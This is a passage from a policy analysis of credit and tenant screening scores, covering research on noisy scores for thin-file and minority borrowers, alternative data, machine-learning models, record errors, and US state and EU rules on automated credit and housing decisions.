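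A court's reasons may matter as much as who wins. A judge could strike down the rule because the CFPB explained it badly or allowed too little time for comments, without deciding what the statute means, and the agency could then try again. A ruling on the statute's wording would last longer, because under *Loper Bright* no later administration could reverse it by rewriting the regulation.

On September 3, 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued New Jersey to challenge rules that require mortgage lenders to show that no less discriminatory alternative exists. The CFPB's rule does not protect lenders from such state laws, so the industry has to challenge them separately.

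## The case that better prediction opens access

Many economists, lenders and companies that build scoring models think inaccurate predictions are a bigger problem than how lenders use them, which is the subject of disparate-impact lawsuits. Credit bureaus have a lot of information about people who have borrowed for decades and very little about people who haven't, a group that includes a disproportionate number of young, low-income, Black and Hispanic adults. A lender that can't tell which of them will repay may refuse most of them. On this view, the remedy is better information, which would let lenders approve more of the people who would repay, without considering race or taking on more bad loans.

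The number of people affected is large, though smaller than researchers long believed. FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests new kinds of lending data, has collected the main estimates. The CFPB reported in 2015 that 11 percent of American adults had no credit record in 2010, but in 2025 it cut that figure to 5.8 percent, partly because it had accidentally left out some data. By 2020 only 2.7 percent had no record, and another 9.8 percent had one too sparse to score, about 32 million people in all. Many more have a thin file that can be scored, but not very reliably. In 2022 Equifax counted 62 million people with two or fewer credit accounts, including some without a score.

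### A good payer with a noisy score

Suppose a lender rates reliability on a scale like a credit score's and approves anyone it estimates at 690 or more. Among applicants with thin files, true reliability averages 640, with a standard deviation of 60. One of them has a true reliability of 720, and her credit record happens to indicate exactly that.

The lender can't know that her record is right, so, as with predicted income, it does best to mix her record with the average for similar people, giving her record a weight of V / (V + N). The table compares a strong signal with a weak one.

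| | Strong signal | Weak signal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 30 | 60 |
| Weight on her own record | 3,600 / (3,600 + 900) = 0.8 | 3,600 / (3,600 + 3,600) = 0.5 |
| Lender's estimate | 0.8 × 720 + 0.2 × 640 = 704 | 0.5 × 720 + 0.5 × 640 = 680 |
| Decision at 690 | Approved | Refused |

Her reliability and her record are the same in both columns, but when the signal is weak, the lender treats her more like the average applicant with a thin file. Most people as reliable as she is would have the same trouble, though not all, because some of their records will be inaccurate. If the errors follow a bell curve, the lender approves 72 percent of applicants with a true reliability of 720 when the signal is strong and 37 percent when it is weak.

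A model fitted to past loans will give less weight to a type of record that has been a poor guide to repayment, even if nobody intends it to. Economist Laura Blattner told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that someone with a short record, such as one credit card and no mortgage, also provides much less information, so a single late payment from years ago can hurt them disproportionately.

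More accurate prediction raises a group's approval rate when the cut-off is above the group's average and lowers it when the cut-off is below. Among all the thin-file applicants in this example, the lender approves about 18 percent with the strong signal and 12 percent with the weak one. With a cut-off of only 590, it would approve 82 percent with the strong signal and 88 percent with the weak one, because the weak signal's errors would mostly get bad risks approved.

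### How much noisier the scores are

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested this on real scores. They used TransUnion credit records for 50 million anonymous consumers from 2009 to 2017, linked to property deeds and marketing data. To include people who were refused mortgages, they checked whether applicants fell 90 days behind on another loan or card in the next two years. They could usually do this because more than 90 percent of applicants had one.

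The economists measured accuracy by the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect score has an AUC of 1. For VantageScore 3.0, the AUC was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. Both groupings are estimates, because they inferred race from names and addresses and used the credit bureau's own predictions of income.

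The difference in accuracy between groups could come from either the formula or the data. If one formula suits the majority and misjudges everyone else, a separate model for each group should fix the problem. Blattner and Nelson built such models, as well as models that gave each group equal influence during training. They tried simple methods and machine learning with 219 variables. None of these changes had much effect on the difference in accuracy.

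The data explained much more of the difference in accuracy between minority and other consumers. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The score was also less accurate for people who had defaulted before. Having few accounts, past defaults and little variety in loan types together explained roughly half of the difference. Most of the rest appeared among people with clean records, whose first default is hard to predict. Blattner and Nelson suspect that minority and low-income workers have less stable incomes, in which case some of the noise comes from their circumstances rather than from bad record-keeping.

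To find out how much the noise matters for approvals, the researchers needed to know how often borrowers right at the cut-off default. Regulators examine banks under the Community Reinvestment Act on a fixed schedule, and banks lend more in low-income areas just before an examination. The extra loans go to people the bank would otherwise have narrowly refused. If a bank makes 10 extra loans and gets 3 extra defaults, the default rate at the cut-off is 30 percent. The further that rate is above the average for all borrowers, the better the lender's information must be at separating safe applicants from risky ones.

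Blattner and Nelson used these and other figures to estimate that the error in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as the error in other applicants' scores. They then simulated a market in which scores were equally precise for both groups and everyone's actual risk stayed the same. The approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half of the gap between the groups. Nearly half of the increase occurred because lenders no longer refused people whose true risk was acceptable.

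For low-income applicants, the same change added only 0.8 points, partly because the better scores also identified borrowers whom lenders had been wrong to approve. This estimate is also less certain, because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to low-income applicants. The study is therefore good evidence that noise contributes to the racial gap in mortgage approvals, but much weaker evidence that better scores would get more poor people approved.

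In another simulation, the gap in mistaken refusals grew when lenders could use only the credit score, without information such as debts relative to income. A landlord who looks at a single number may be widening the gap in the same way.

### What a sharper score would reveal

Blattner and Nelson's simulation estimates the effect of equal precision but doesn't show how to achieve it. It also holds risk fixed, and newer evidence suggests that differences in repayment are large. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people, which let them use recorded race instead of guessing it. By age 30, about 91 percent of people had a credit report, with little difference by race. Yet in 2020 the average VantageScore 4.0 was 719 for white people, 670 for Hispanic people and 621 for Black people.

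Missed payments were the main reason for these gaps. By age 30, 73 percent of Black people had a debt at least 90 days overdue on their credit report, compared with 36 percent of white people. The overdue debt was most often an unpaid phone, television or power bill that had gone to a debt collector. Differences in income and wealth explained at most about a third of the gap.

Bakker and colleagues found that, among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 percent of the Black borrowers and 47 percent of the white borrowers fell seriously behind on a debt in the next four years. The score understated the difference in repayment between the groups. Of their results, this is the hardest to reconcile with the view that noise is to blame. VantageScore found no such bias in its own 2022 study, but it guessed borrowers' race from ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced VantageScore's result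 and traced most of the disagreement to that guess.

Blattner and Nelson showed in simulations that random errors in credit scores are enough to make default rates differ between groups at the same score. If one group is riskier on average, a member of that group with a 650 is more likely than others with a 650 to have been scored too high. But correcting the errors would raise some Black borrowers' scores and lower others', and the average gap between Black and white borrowers could grow.

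Bakker and colleagues also found that, among people with the same later payment records, reliable Black borrowers tended to start with lower scores than equally reliable white borrowers. This was true even though the scores overstated Black borrowers' creditworthiness on average. The conflict between calibration and equal error rates therefore appears in national data too. Better prediction helps reliable borrowers most, and it can do so even if the gap between group averages remains.

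### Rent, utility bills and new mortgage scores

Many people with little borrowing history have paid rent and electricity bills for years, but their credit reports often omit those payments. An unpaid electricity bill, however, can appear on the report if it goes to a debt collector. Adding the paid bills would help these people show lenders that they pay what they owe.

Federal housing agencies have now moved in this direction. Since the late 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had relied on one version of the FICO score, Classic FICO. A 2018 law required a process for approving others. According to Fannie Mae's guide for lenders, they have been able to choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 since July 2025. According to Orrick (2026), the agencies announced on April 22, 2026, that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would begin accepting loans assessed with VantageScore 4.0 and, later, FICO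 Score 10T, and that the FHA would permit both scores for the loans it insures.

The change began with a limited rollout of VantageScore 4.0 to 21 approved lenders, according to MBA NewsLink's *Breaking Advocacy Update*. Nunes (2026) reported in *GSEs Release Historical FICO 10T Data, Expand VantageScore 4.0 file* that in July, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released past FICO 10T scores and more of the VantageScore data so that lenders could compare the new models with the old one.

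Both new scores count rent and utility payments, according to *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac to Accept New Credit Score Models* (Meenan, 2026). They also use "trended" data, which Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026) describes as 24 months of a borrower's behavior instead of a snapshot. Suppose two people each owe $3,000 on their cards today, but two years ago one owed $6,000 and the other owed nothing. They look the same in a snapshot, while trended data shows that one is paying off debt and the other is taking on more.

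The Minneapolis Fed notes that VantageScore says its 4.0 model covers 94 percent of American adults, but people who get a score may still get a low one. The averages of 719 and 621 that Bakker and colleagues found are VantageScore 4.0 scores, so the new model also shows a wide racial gap. It might still assess individuals within each group more accurately than Classic FICO does.

A score also can't include rent payments that nobody has reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Adopt Alternative Credit Scores* explains that tenants can sign up with vendors and pay to have their rent reported. Tenants who do so are probably more organized and more confident of paying on time than those who don't, so any rise in their scores would be weak evidence of what would happen if every landlord reported every payment.

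Including late payments would make rent records more informative but also riskier for tenants. Someone who withholds rent because the heating is broken could end up with a missed payment on their credit report. Reporting only on-time payments avoids this, but lenders could then start to treat a missing rent record as a bad sign. More records also may not make scores equally accurate for everyone. When Blattner and Nelson added payday loan records to their models, the accuracy gap between groups did not shrink.

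### Reading the bank account

Cash-flow data comes from a person's bank accounts, usually with their permission, and shows their wages, their bill payments and how much money is left before the next payday. A credit report contains almost none of this. In principle, cash-flow data should be especially useful for assessing someone who has never borrowed but has held a steady job for years.

FinRegLab's 2025 study is one of the most careful public tests. It covered about 750,000 people who had opened a new credit account between April 2018 and March 2019, and combined their credit records with bank data from before the account opened. The researchers built models to predict which accounts would default within a year. Some models used logistic regression, the traditional method, and others used gradient boosting. In a simulation, a cautious lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of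 default was 3 percent or less.

| Model | AUC | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Credit records, traditional method | 0.865 | 65.2% |
| Credit and bank records, traditional method | 0.868 | 65.7% |
| Credit records, machine learning | 0.883 | 67.7% |
| Credit and bank records, machine learning | 0.885 | 68.2% |

The largest improvement came from switching to machine learning, which increased approvals by nearly 4 percent relative to the traditional method and reduced by at least 9 percent the share of later defaulters who were approved. FinRegLab calculates that a 4 percent increase would mean about two million more credit cards a year. Adding bank data raised approvals by only half a percentage point in each pair of models. When the simulated lender accepted more risk, the gains in approvals shrank or became losses, as in the example with the lower cut-off.

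The modest result for bank data may understate its value. Everyone in the sample had a loan, which the researchers used to match bank and credit records, and the study excluded people without a credit score. The sample therefore included few of the people cash-flow data should help most. FinRegLab believes the results would have been stronger with more of them, but says it can't be sure. JP Morgan Chase and Capital One, two banks with an interest in the subject, supported the publication. In a separate 2025 study of small-business lending, FinRegLab found that cash-flow data improved default predictions in every segment of borrowers.

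FinRegLab found gains from machine learning, while Blattner and Nelson found that better algorithms made little difference. These findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things. A new method can rank everyone more accurately without narrowing the gap in accuracy between minority borrowers and others.

### Who gains from a flexible model

The main objection to relying on better prediction is that it may mostly benefit people who were already doing well. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on American mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simulation of a simple credit market, the new models increased differences in interest rates both between and within groups.

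One possible explanation is what Fuster and colleagues call "triangulation", in which a powerful model infers borrowers' race from other variables and lenders charge them more as a result. The other is "flexibility", meaning the model fits the real relationship between a variable and default more closely. This can hurt a group even when race makes no difference to risk.

Suppose there are 600 borrowers at each of three incomes. Whatever their race, 20 percent of those with an income of $30,000 default, as do 8 percent of those with $60,000 and 5 percent of those with $90,000. A traditional model fits a straight line to these default rates, while a flexible one matches them exactly.

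| Income | Straight-line prediction | Flexible prediction | Change | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 18.5% | 20% | +1.5 | 150 people | 450 people |
| $60,000 | 11% | 8% | −3 | 400 people | 200 people |
| $90,000 | 3.5% | 5% | +1.5 | 350 people | 250 people |

The flexible model predicts risk correctly at every income level and does not use group membership, but average predicted risk still falls by half a point in group A and rises by half a point in group B. Predicted risk falls for 44 percent of group A and 22 percent of group B. The groups differ because the straight-line model understated the risk of the poorest borrowers, more of whom were in group B.

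To separate the two explanations, Fuster and colleagues added each borrower's race to the traditional model. If machine learning predicted better because it inferred race, this addition should have produced much of the same improvement. It produced little, so they attributed most of the change to flexibility. If anything, the test overstates the role of triangulation. In the example, adding race would improve the straight-line model somewhat, but only because race is correlated with the incomes where the line fits badly.

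This is a harder problem for policy than a hidden proxy would be, because a regulator could forbid a model to infer race and still leave most of the unequal effect in place. Supporters of better prediction reply that a borrower whose predicted risk rises from 18.5 to 20 percent was always that risky, and that lending people money they can't repay does them no favor. That is a reasonable defense of accuracy, but it doesn't show that accuracy will open access for everyone. In this example, greater accuracy reduces access for the poorest borrowers.

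In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) compared a widely used credit score with their own machine-learning model and found that the score misclassified many people, especially those it rated low. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers and improved these borrowers' standing. FinRegLab also found better predictions for every racial group it examined, and its best model had the highest approval rates for most groups at most cut-offs.

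The studies may disagree partly because they used different baselines. Albanesi and Vamossy compared their model with a commercial score used for all kinds of credit, whereas Fuster and colleagues compared theirs with a traditional model of mortgage default. The results also depend on the cut-off and on whether a study counts approvals or compares prices. The studies support the claim that better models can reduce errors for people with poor records, but a lender would have to check for itself whether a given model narrows the racial gap.

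### Privacy, proxies and price

Better prediction usually requires more information, and bank records disclose far more than credit reports. The data company in FinRegLab's study sorted transactions into 64 categories. Its files included the date, amount and description of each payment, going back almost three years for some people. Such records can reveal a medical condition, a religious donation or a separation. Lenders normally need a person's consent to see them, but consent means less when the person expects to be refused without it. If most good borrowers share their bank records, lenders may become suspicious of people who don't.

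The usual reply is that applicants can at least choose whether to share bank data, while credit bureaus collect data on them without asking. A lender could also receive a few summary figures, such as average income and lowest monthly balance, instead of every purchase. That would be less intrusive but somewhat less accurate, since FinRegLab's models used many variables.

Any new data source can also supply new proxies. Regular transfers to relatives abroad may indicate national origin as well as spare cash. But direct information can make other proxies less useful. Suppose, in the earlier income example, wage deposits in a bank account cut the error in a person's own signal from $16,330 to $5,000. The best weight for the neighborhood falls from 0.4 to 25 / (400 + 25) = 0.06. The two applicants who earn $60,000 now have predicted incomes of about $61,200 and $58,800, and the landlord approves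 both.

The best argument for better data is probably that it removes an unfair difference by making the prediction more accurate. This works when the new information measures the person directly. Data on which shops someone uses or which phone they own is less likely to do this, because it indicates the kind of person they are more than their income.

Access to credit can be expensive. A lender that can sort borrowers finely can charge each according to risk, so someone it used to refuse may get a card with a high interest rate. Fuster and colleagues' simulation suggests that price differences between borrowers could grow. Lenders answer that the alternative is often worse, and Bakker and colleagues provide some support for this, finding that groups with lower scores rely more on payday loans and pawn shops. The argument applies less well to apartments, where landlords often refuse applicants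 who fall short instead of charging them more.

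## The case for keeping some scores out of housing decisions

Many tenant advocates and some scholars doubt the assumption behind work on fairer or more accurate tenant scores, that landlords should use the scores at all. They want the law to stop landlords from considering certain kinds of information, and to stop software from rejecting applicants before a person has looked at their applications.

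Advocates of keeping some scores out of housing decisions argue that a landlord should have good evidence before refusing anyone. Someone who can't get a credit card can usually manage without one, but a family that no landlord will accept may end up in a motel, a car or a shelter. Advocates say tenant scores seldom provide good evidence, because vendors rarely show in public that the scores predict missed rent, and because the records behind them are often wrong.

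They add that no adjustment can make up for an irrelevant input. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants have an old medical debt, and 94 percent of applicants would pay their rent on time with or without such a debt. A landlord who refuses all 200 turns away 188 people who would have paid, and the share of tenants who fall behind stays at 6 percent. Refusing only 100 of them would still turn away 94 people who would have paid. Even if the landlord adjusted the rule to refuse every racial group at the same rate, applicants would still be refused over a debt that doesn't predict whether they will pay.

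TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), a report by a California advocacy group, describes some products that invite this objection. In a 2019 sample report, the screening company Naborly predicted whether an applicant would damage the property and considered their "suitability to the rental property", without making clear what data it used for either judgment. Another company, Tract, advertised software that searches public social records for signs of undisclosed pets or smoking. But most tenant scores are based mainly on credit, eviction and criminal records, whose relevance is harder to judge.

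### Do the records predict missed rent?

People with low credit scores may well miss rent more often, since an overdue card bill can be a sign that money is short. But as the National Consumer Law Center complains, there is little public evidence either way. A good test would compare how often tenants with high and low scores fell behind on rent, using the ledgers of a landlord who accepted both instead of screening by score.

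Eviction filings are a poor substitute for payment records, because they depend partly on the landlord's patience. *Nonpayment and Eviction in the Rental Housing Market* (2024), by the economists Humphries, Nelson and colleagues, uses payment ledgers for individual leases in places with many evictions. Tenants often missed payments, landlords often tolerated it, and many tenants recovered.

The evidence on criminal records is somewhat better. *Success in Housing* (Warren, 2019) studied about 10,500 households in buildings run by four affordable-housing providers in Minnesota. It compared how often tenancies ended badly, for example in eviction, for residents with and without past convictions, allowing for other differences between them. Eleven of 15 types of offense made no statistically significant difference. The other four raised the chance of a bad ending by 3 to 9 percentage points,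 and the effect faded as the offense got older.

Warren's study covered only tenants whom housing providers had already accepted. If the providers took only the most promising applicants with criminal records, the study understates the risk of accepting the rest. It is therefore better evidence against blanket bans and very long look-back periods than against checking records at all.

Vouchers weaken the case for credit checks even if credit scores predict missed rent. For the $1,600 apartment, a voucher pays $1,104 and the tenant pays $496. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the three-step test, that 6 percent of tenants with high scores and 15 percent of those with low scores fall two months behind.

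| Tenant | Owes each month | Expected loss to the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| High score, no voucher | $1,600 | 6% × $3,200 = $192 |
| Low score, no voucher | $1,600 | 15% × $3,200 = $480 |
| Low score, voucher | $496 | 15% × $992 = $149 |

The tenant with a low score and a voucher poses the lowest financial risk of the three, but a landlord with a fixed cut-off rejects that tenant and accepts the first. The calculation leaves out property damage, legal costs and the chance that the family loses its voucher, any of which could change the ranking. But voucher holders normally pay about 30 percent of their income toward rent, an amount meant to be affordable, so the 15 percent figure may be too high for them. A landlord can't tell which correction is larger from a score designed for people who pay the whole rent themselves.

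### How often the records are wrong

*Inaccuracies in Eviction Records* (Porton, Gromis and Desmond, 2021) estimates, from 3.6 million court records in 12 states, that 22 percent of eviction records are ambiguous or misleading. A landlord who sees one of these records often can't tell whether the tenant did anything wrong. Some of these tenants may have owed months of rent, so the figure is not the share of tenants with an eviction record who did nothing wrong.

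An accurate record can also mislead. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening* points out that housing advisers regularly tell tenants to withhold rent until the landlord either makes repairs or files for eviction, so that a judge can order the repairs. Such a filing isn't evidence that the tenant can't pay, but it can stay on their record for years, even if the court dismisses the case.

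*The Problem with Criminal Records* (Lageson and Stewart, 2024) compared the official state records of 101 people in New Jersey with what private background checks reported about them. One check came from a company regulated under federal credit-reporting law and the other from an unregulated website. The regulated check contained at least one false entry for 60 percent of participants, and the unregulated one for 50 percent. Each check also omitted at least one real entry for about nine in ten participants. The sample is small and consists of people with records, so these rates don't apply to renters in general. The missing entries are a problem for landlords too, because they pay for checks that omit much of what they want to know.

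Another problem is that screening companies sometimes attach someone else's record to an applicant. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights cites reporters who found hundreds of federal lawsuits over such errors, usually involving people with similar names. The number of lawsuits doesn't show how often this happens, because most people who lose an apartment this way never sue and many never find out.

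Federal law lets people dispute errors in their records, but a screening company generally has 30 days to investigate, and few landlords will hold an apartment that long. Landlords and vendors can fairly argue that errors are a reason to correct records rather than exclude them, but in a fast-moving rental market, the records would have to be accurate before anyone applies. If a type of record can't meet that standard, leaving it out may be the only correction that helps the applicant in time.

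### What landlords do with a recommendation

An error does less damage if the landlord reads the underlying record and asks about it. To find out how many do, TechEquity and Wonyoung So, a doctoral student at MIT, surveyed 407 landlords and 1,106 renters in California in January and February 2024. A market research company recruited and paid the participants, who had to pass an attention check.

Thirty-seven percent of the landlords said they followed the vendor's score or recommendation, and 60 percent said they reviewed it individually. About 21 percent received predictions of future behavior, such as property damage or missed payments. Only 3 percent of renters could name the company that had screened them. Most named their landlord or property manager instead, so they would be unlikely to know where to send a correction.

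TechEquity also reports that 38 percent of landlords received a score or a recommendation without the underlying records. Including landlords who received both, but no records, raises this to about 40 percent. That figure is probably too high. The survey's option for receiving records included the word "only", so landlords who received records along with a recommendation may not have ticked it, and earlier research found that most landlords do get the records.

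Small landlords seemed to depend more on the recommendations. About 40 percent of owners with one to four units followed the vendor's advice, compared with about 33 percent of other owners. These small owners made up 57 percent of the sample and 62 percent of those who followed the advice. In a sample this size, the seven-point difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

TechEquity estimates that as many as 2.2 million California renter households face screening that doesn't comply with the Fair Housing Act, a figure it gets by applying the 37 percent to all 5.9 million renter households. The survey doesn't support this estimate, because large landlords house far more people than small ones and following a recommendation is not illegal in itself. Black and Latino renters in the survey were much less likely than white renters to report that a landlord had accepted them,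 even after the researchers adjusted for income, but TechEquity acknowledges that this doesn't show that automated screening was the cause. The survey's main contribution is its finding that a large minority of landlords say they let a vendor's output determine their decisions, which means that the vendor's errors and choices of input often go unchecked.

### Evidence that depends on past injustice

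Some objections to tenant scores would remain even if every record were accurate. The philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that relying on evidence of a past wrong can compound that wrong. A family that segregation kept poor is harmed again when a landlord counts the results of that poverty against it.

*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) argues that this principle is too broad. It compares two systems for deciding where to send police patrols. One uses historical crime records to forecast where crime will happen, and the other uses cameras spread evenly across the city to detect crimes as they occur. Both send more patrols to minority neighborhoods, where innocent residents suffer most from mistakes. Both therefore compound the injustice that helped cause the crime, yet many people find the forecasts more unfair than the cameras.

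Loi and colleagues explain the difference with a test, which is to work out why the evidence predicts the outcome and then ask whether it would still do so in a similar world without the injustice. Camera footage passes because a camera would still record whoever was there. Historical crime locations would mostly stop being informative, because without segregation and disinvestment crime would not cluster in the same places. Crime would still cluster around a busy station, so forecasts based on crowds pass. When evidence fails the test, people should be more cautious about using it to impose burdens on someone, but the failure can also be a reason to use the same evidence to help them.

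They briefly apply the test to credit and conclude that, without segregation, a ZIP code would probably not predict creditworthiness. The neighborhood mean in the predicted-income example would fail for a similar reason, at least to the extent that segregation sorted people into richer and poorer areas. The test can also divide a single variable. In the earlier scorecard, part of the penalty for moving reflected the risk of moving itself, and the rest came from a difference in family savings between groups. If past discrimination caused that difference, only the first part of the penalty would exist in a just world.

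But the test protects fewer tenants than many advocates would like. Low income makes it harder to pay rent in any society that charges rent, so the test allows landlords to consider an applicant's income, even if it is low because of discrimination. Loi and colleagues accept a similar result in medicine. If a scarce drug works less well in people with diabetes, doctors may consider that when deciding who gets it, even though injustice has made diabetes more common in some groups.

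One objection is that nobody knows what a world without segregation would look like. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough, as it is for any other claim about what would have happened. That reply works for ZIP codes but is less convincing for a credit file with dozens of entries, each with several causes. A regulator would also have trouble using this standard to write a list of permitted inputs.

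A more practical objection is that evidence can depend on injustice and still be accurate. Suppose applicants from one neighborhood miss rent twice as often as others, entirely because of past discrimination. An owner of four apartments who ignores this will lose money to correct a wrong they did not commit. Loi and colleagues ask for caution rather than a ban, which weakens the objection but doesn't answer it.

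One of their medical examples suggests a better answer. Some patients do badly on a treatment because they can't get to follow-up appointments, and the right response is to provide transport rather than withhold the treatment. The equivalent in housing is a voucher or a public fund that covers missed rent, so that taxpayers bear the cost instead of the landlord or the applicant. The argument from injustice is therefore most persuasive where such support already exists. It is a good reason to limit credit checks on voucher holders, but a weaker reason to make private landlords ignore accurate information about other applicants.

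### Limits on credit checks and eviction records

Roughly twenty states and many cities have laws against source-of-income discrimination, which forbid landlords from rejecting applicants because they would pay with a voucher or another lawful source of income. These laws alone don't stop a landlord from setting a credit cut-off that most voucher holders fail.

California closed much of that gap with Senate Bill 267, which took effect in January 2024. If an applicant has a government rent subsidy, the landlord may not use their credit history without first offering them another way to show that they can pay their share of the rent. The applicant can provide evidence such as benefit payments, pay records or bank statements, and the landlord must consider it in place of the credit history. In the example above, the applicant would have to show that they could afford $496 a month, which is what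 the landlord needs to know. The choice is the applicant's, so someone with good credit can rely on it instead of handing over bank statements.

California also keeps most eviction cases out of public view unless the landlord wins within 60 days of filing. Closing the file from the start matters because screening companies copy court records in bulk and may keep a record that a court later seals. The rule protects tenants whose cases were dismissed or whose landlords filed to pressure them. It also hides some real arrears, for instance when a tenant who owed months of rent agreed to move out. A landlord can still ask a previous landlord for a reference, but that is slower, and the previous landlord may have reasons not to be honest.

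Each of these laws removes a particular record in a particular situation, so landlords can easily tell what to do. None of them requires proof of a racial gap, which makes them easier to use than disparate impact law for a tenant who has no access to a company's data. However, a rule written for one kind of record does not cover other kinds that vendors later start using.

### Colorado's rewritten AI law

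Colorado has taken a broader approach that regulates the decision instead of the inputs. In 2024 it passed a general AI law that would have required companies to take care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, but the law never took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the new law applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it.

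The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers leases, home purchases and lending, and does not ban any input to the software used in these decisions. A landlord must tell applicants if software materially influences its decisions. If it refuses someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant can then ask how to correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. That person must have the power to overturn the decision, must look at the primary evidence and may not simply default to the software's output.

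Two qualifications weaken these rights. A landlord has to offer a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and one who has already rented the apartment to someone else will probably say it isn't. The right to correct data excludes predictions and scores, so an applicant could remove another person's shoplifting charge from the file but could not make a vendor stop deducting points for an old medical debt.

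Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature set aside $46,190 and assumed the work would take less than half of one employee's time. The attorney general published draft rules on October 6, 2026, and promised in an accompanying letter to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organizations have jointly asked for stronger rules.

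The liability provision could matter more than the notices. In a case under Colorado's discrimination laws, a vendor can be liable if a landlord used its product as intended and the product materially influenced the decision. Fault is then divided between the vendor and the landlord, and neither can use a contract to shift its share to the other. This gives Colorado tenants a clearer way to hold the vendor liable than the CoreLogic ruling left under federal law. They still have to prove unlawful discrimination, and the law doesn't cover marketing, so it won't help someone whose estimated income keeps them off a bank's mailing list.

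California's own rules on automated decisions start on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they require businesses to let people opt out of automation or appeal to a human. But the rules cover only larger businesses, such as those with more than about $28 million in annual revenue, and only systems that make decisions without meaningful human involvement. They therefore don't cover a small landlord who follows every automated recommendation, and a large landlord can avoid them by having a trained employee really review each case.

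### Scores under European law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which predates the EU's AI law, generally forbids decisions with serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. It makes exceptions when a contract requires such a decision, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. For years credit bureaus could say that they only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

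The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), it was the first time the Court had interpreted Article 22. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit bureau, and not just the lender, must then comply with Article 22. The judges in the CoreLogic case reasoned in nearly the opposite way, treating the landlord's choices as separating the vendor from the refusal. But the products differed, since CoreLogic's returned matching records and SCHUFA's returned a probability of repayment.

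On the same day, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited an input to credit scores. It announced in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) that credit bureaus may not keep information about a person's release from old debts for a prolonged period. Germany's public insolvency register deletes such entries after six months, but SCHUFA had kept them for three years.

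A third ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), concerned an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessor had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula is not enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If the assessor claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs its interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. A tenant in the SafeRent case had no comparable right to learn what had counted against her.

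The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that build and use credit scores. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so they must meet standards for data quality, documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them. The new date for stand-alone systems such as credit scores is December 2, 2027, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for the leasing industry. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the change is in force and adds that it gives companies a wider legal basis for using personal data to look for bias.

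High-risk systems remain legal, so TechEquity is wrong to say that the EU has made predictive tenant screening illegal. The act does ban "social scoring", which covers rating people on their social behavior or personal traits and then treating them badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. The ban might cover a product that judged tenants by their social media posts, but it would not cover an ordinary credit score.

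### What landlords do instead

Landlords reply that they have to choose between applicants somehow. Without scores, they may demand larger deposits or higher incomes, or rely on their impression of each person, which could be worse for the groups the restrictions are meant to help. TechEquity's survey gives some idea of how they already respond when an applicant falls short of their standards:

| Standard the applicant fails | Refuse automatically | Review individually | Ask for a larger deposit |
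|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction history | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| Debt | 49% | 27% | 23% |
| Income relative to rent | 39% | 34% | 25% |

The survey answers show that landlords already treat deposits as a substitute for screening, but not whether they would use them more without scores. Many families can't afford an extra month's deposit on a $1,600 apartment, though some would rather pay it than be refused. Since July 2024, after the survey, California has limited most deposits to one month's rent, with an exception for some small owners. The limit protects tenants who would have got the apartment anyway. Combined with limits on screening, it also leaves landlords fewer ways to protect themselves against a risky tenant, so some may become stricter about what they can still ask applicants.

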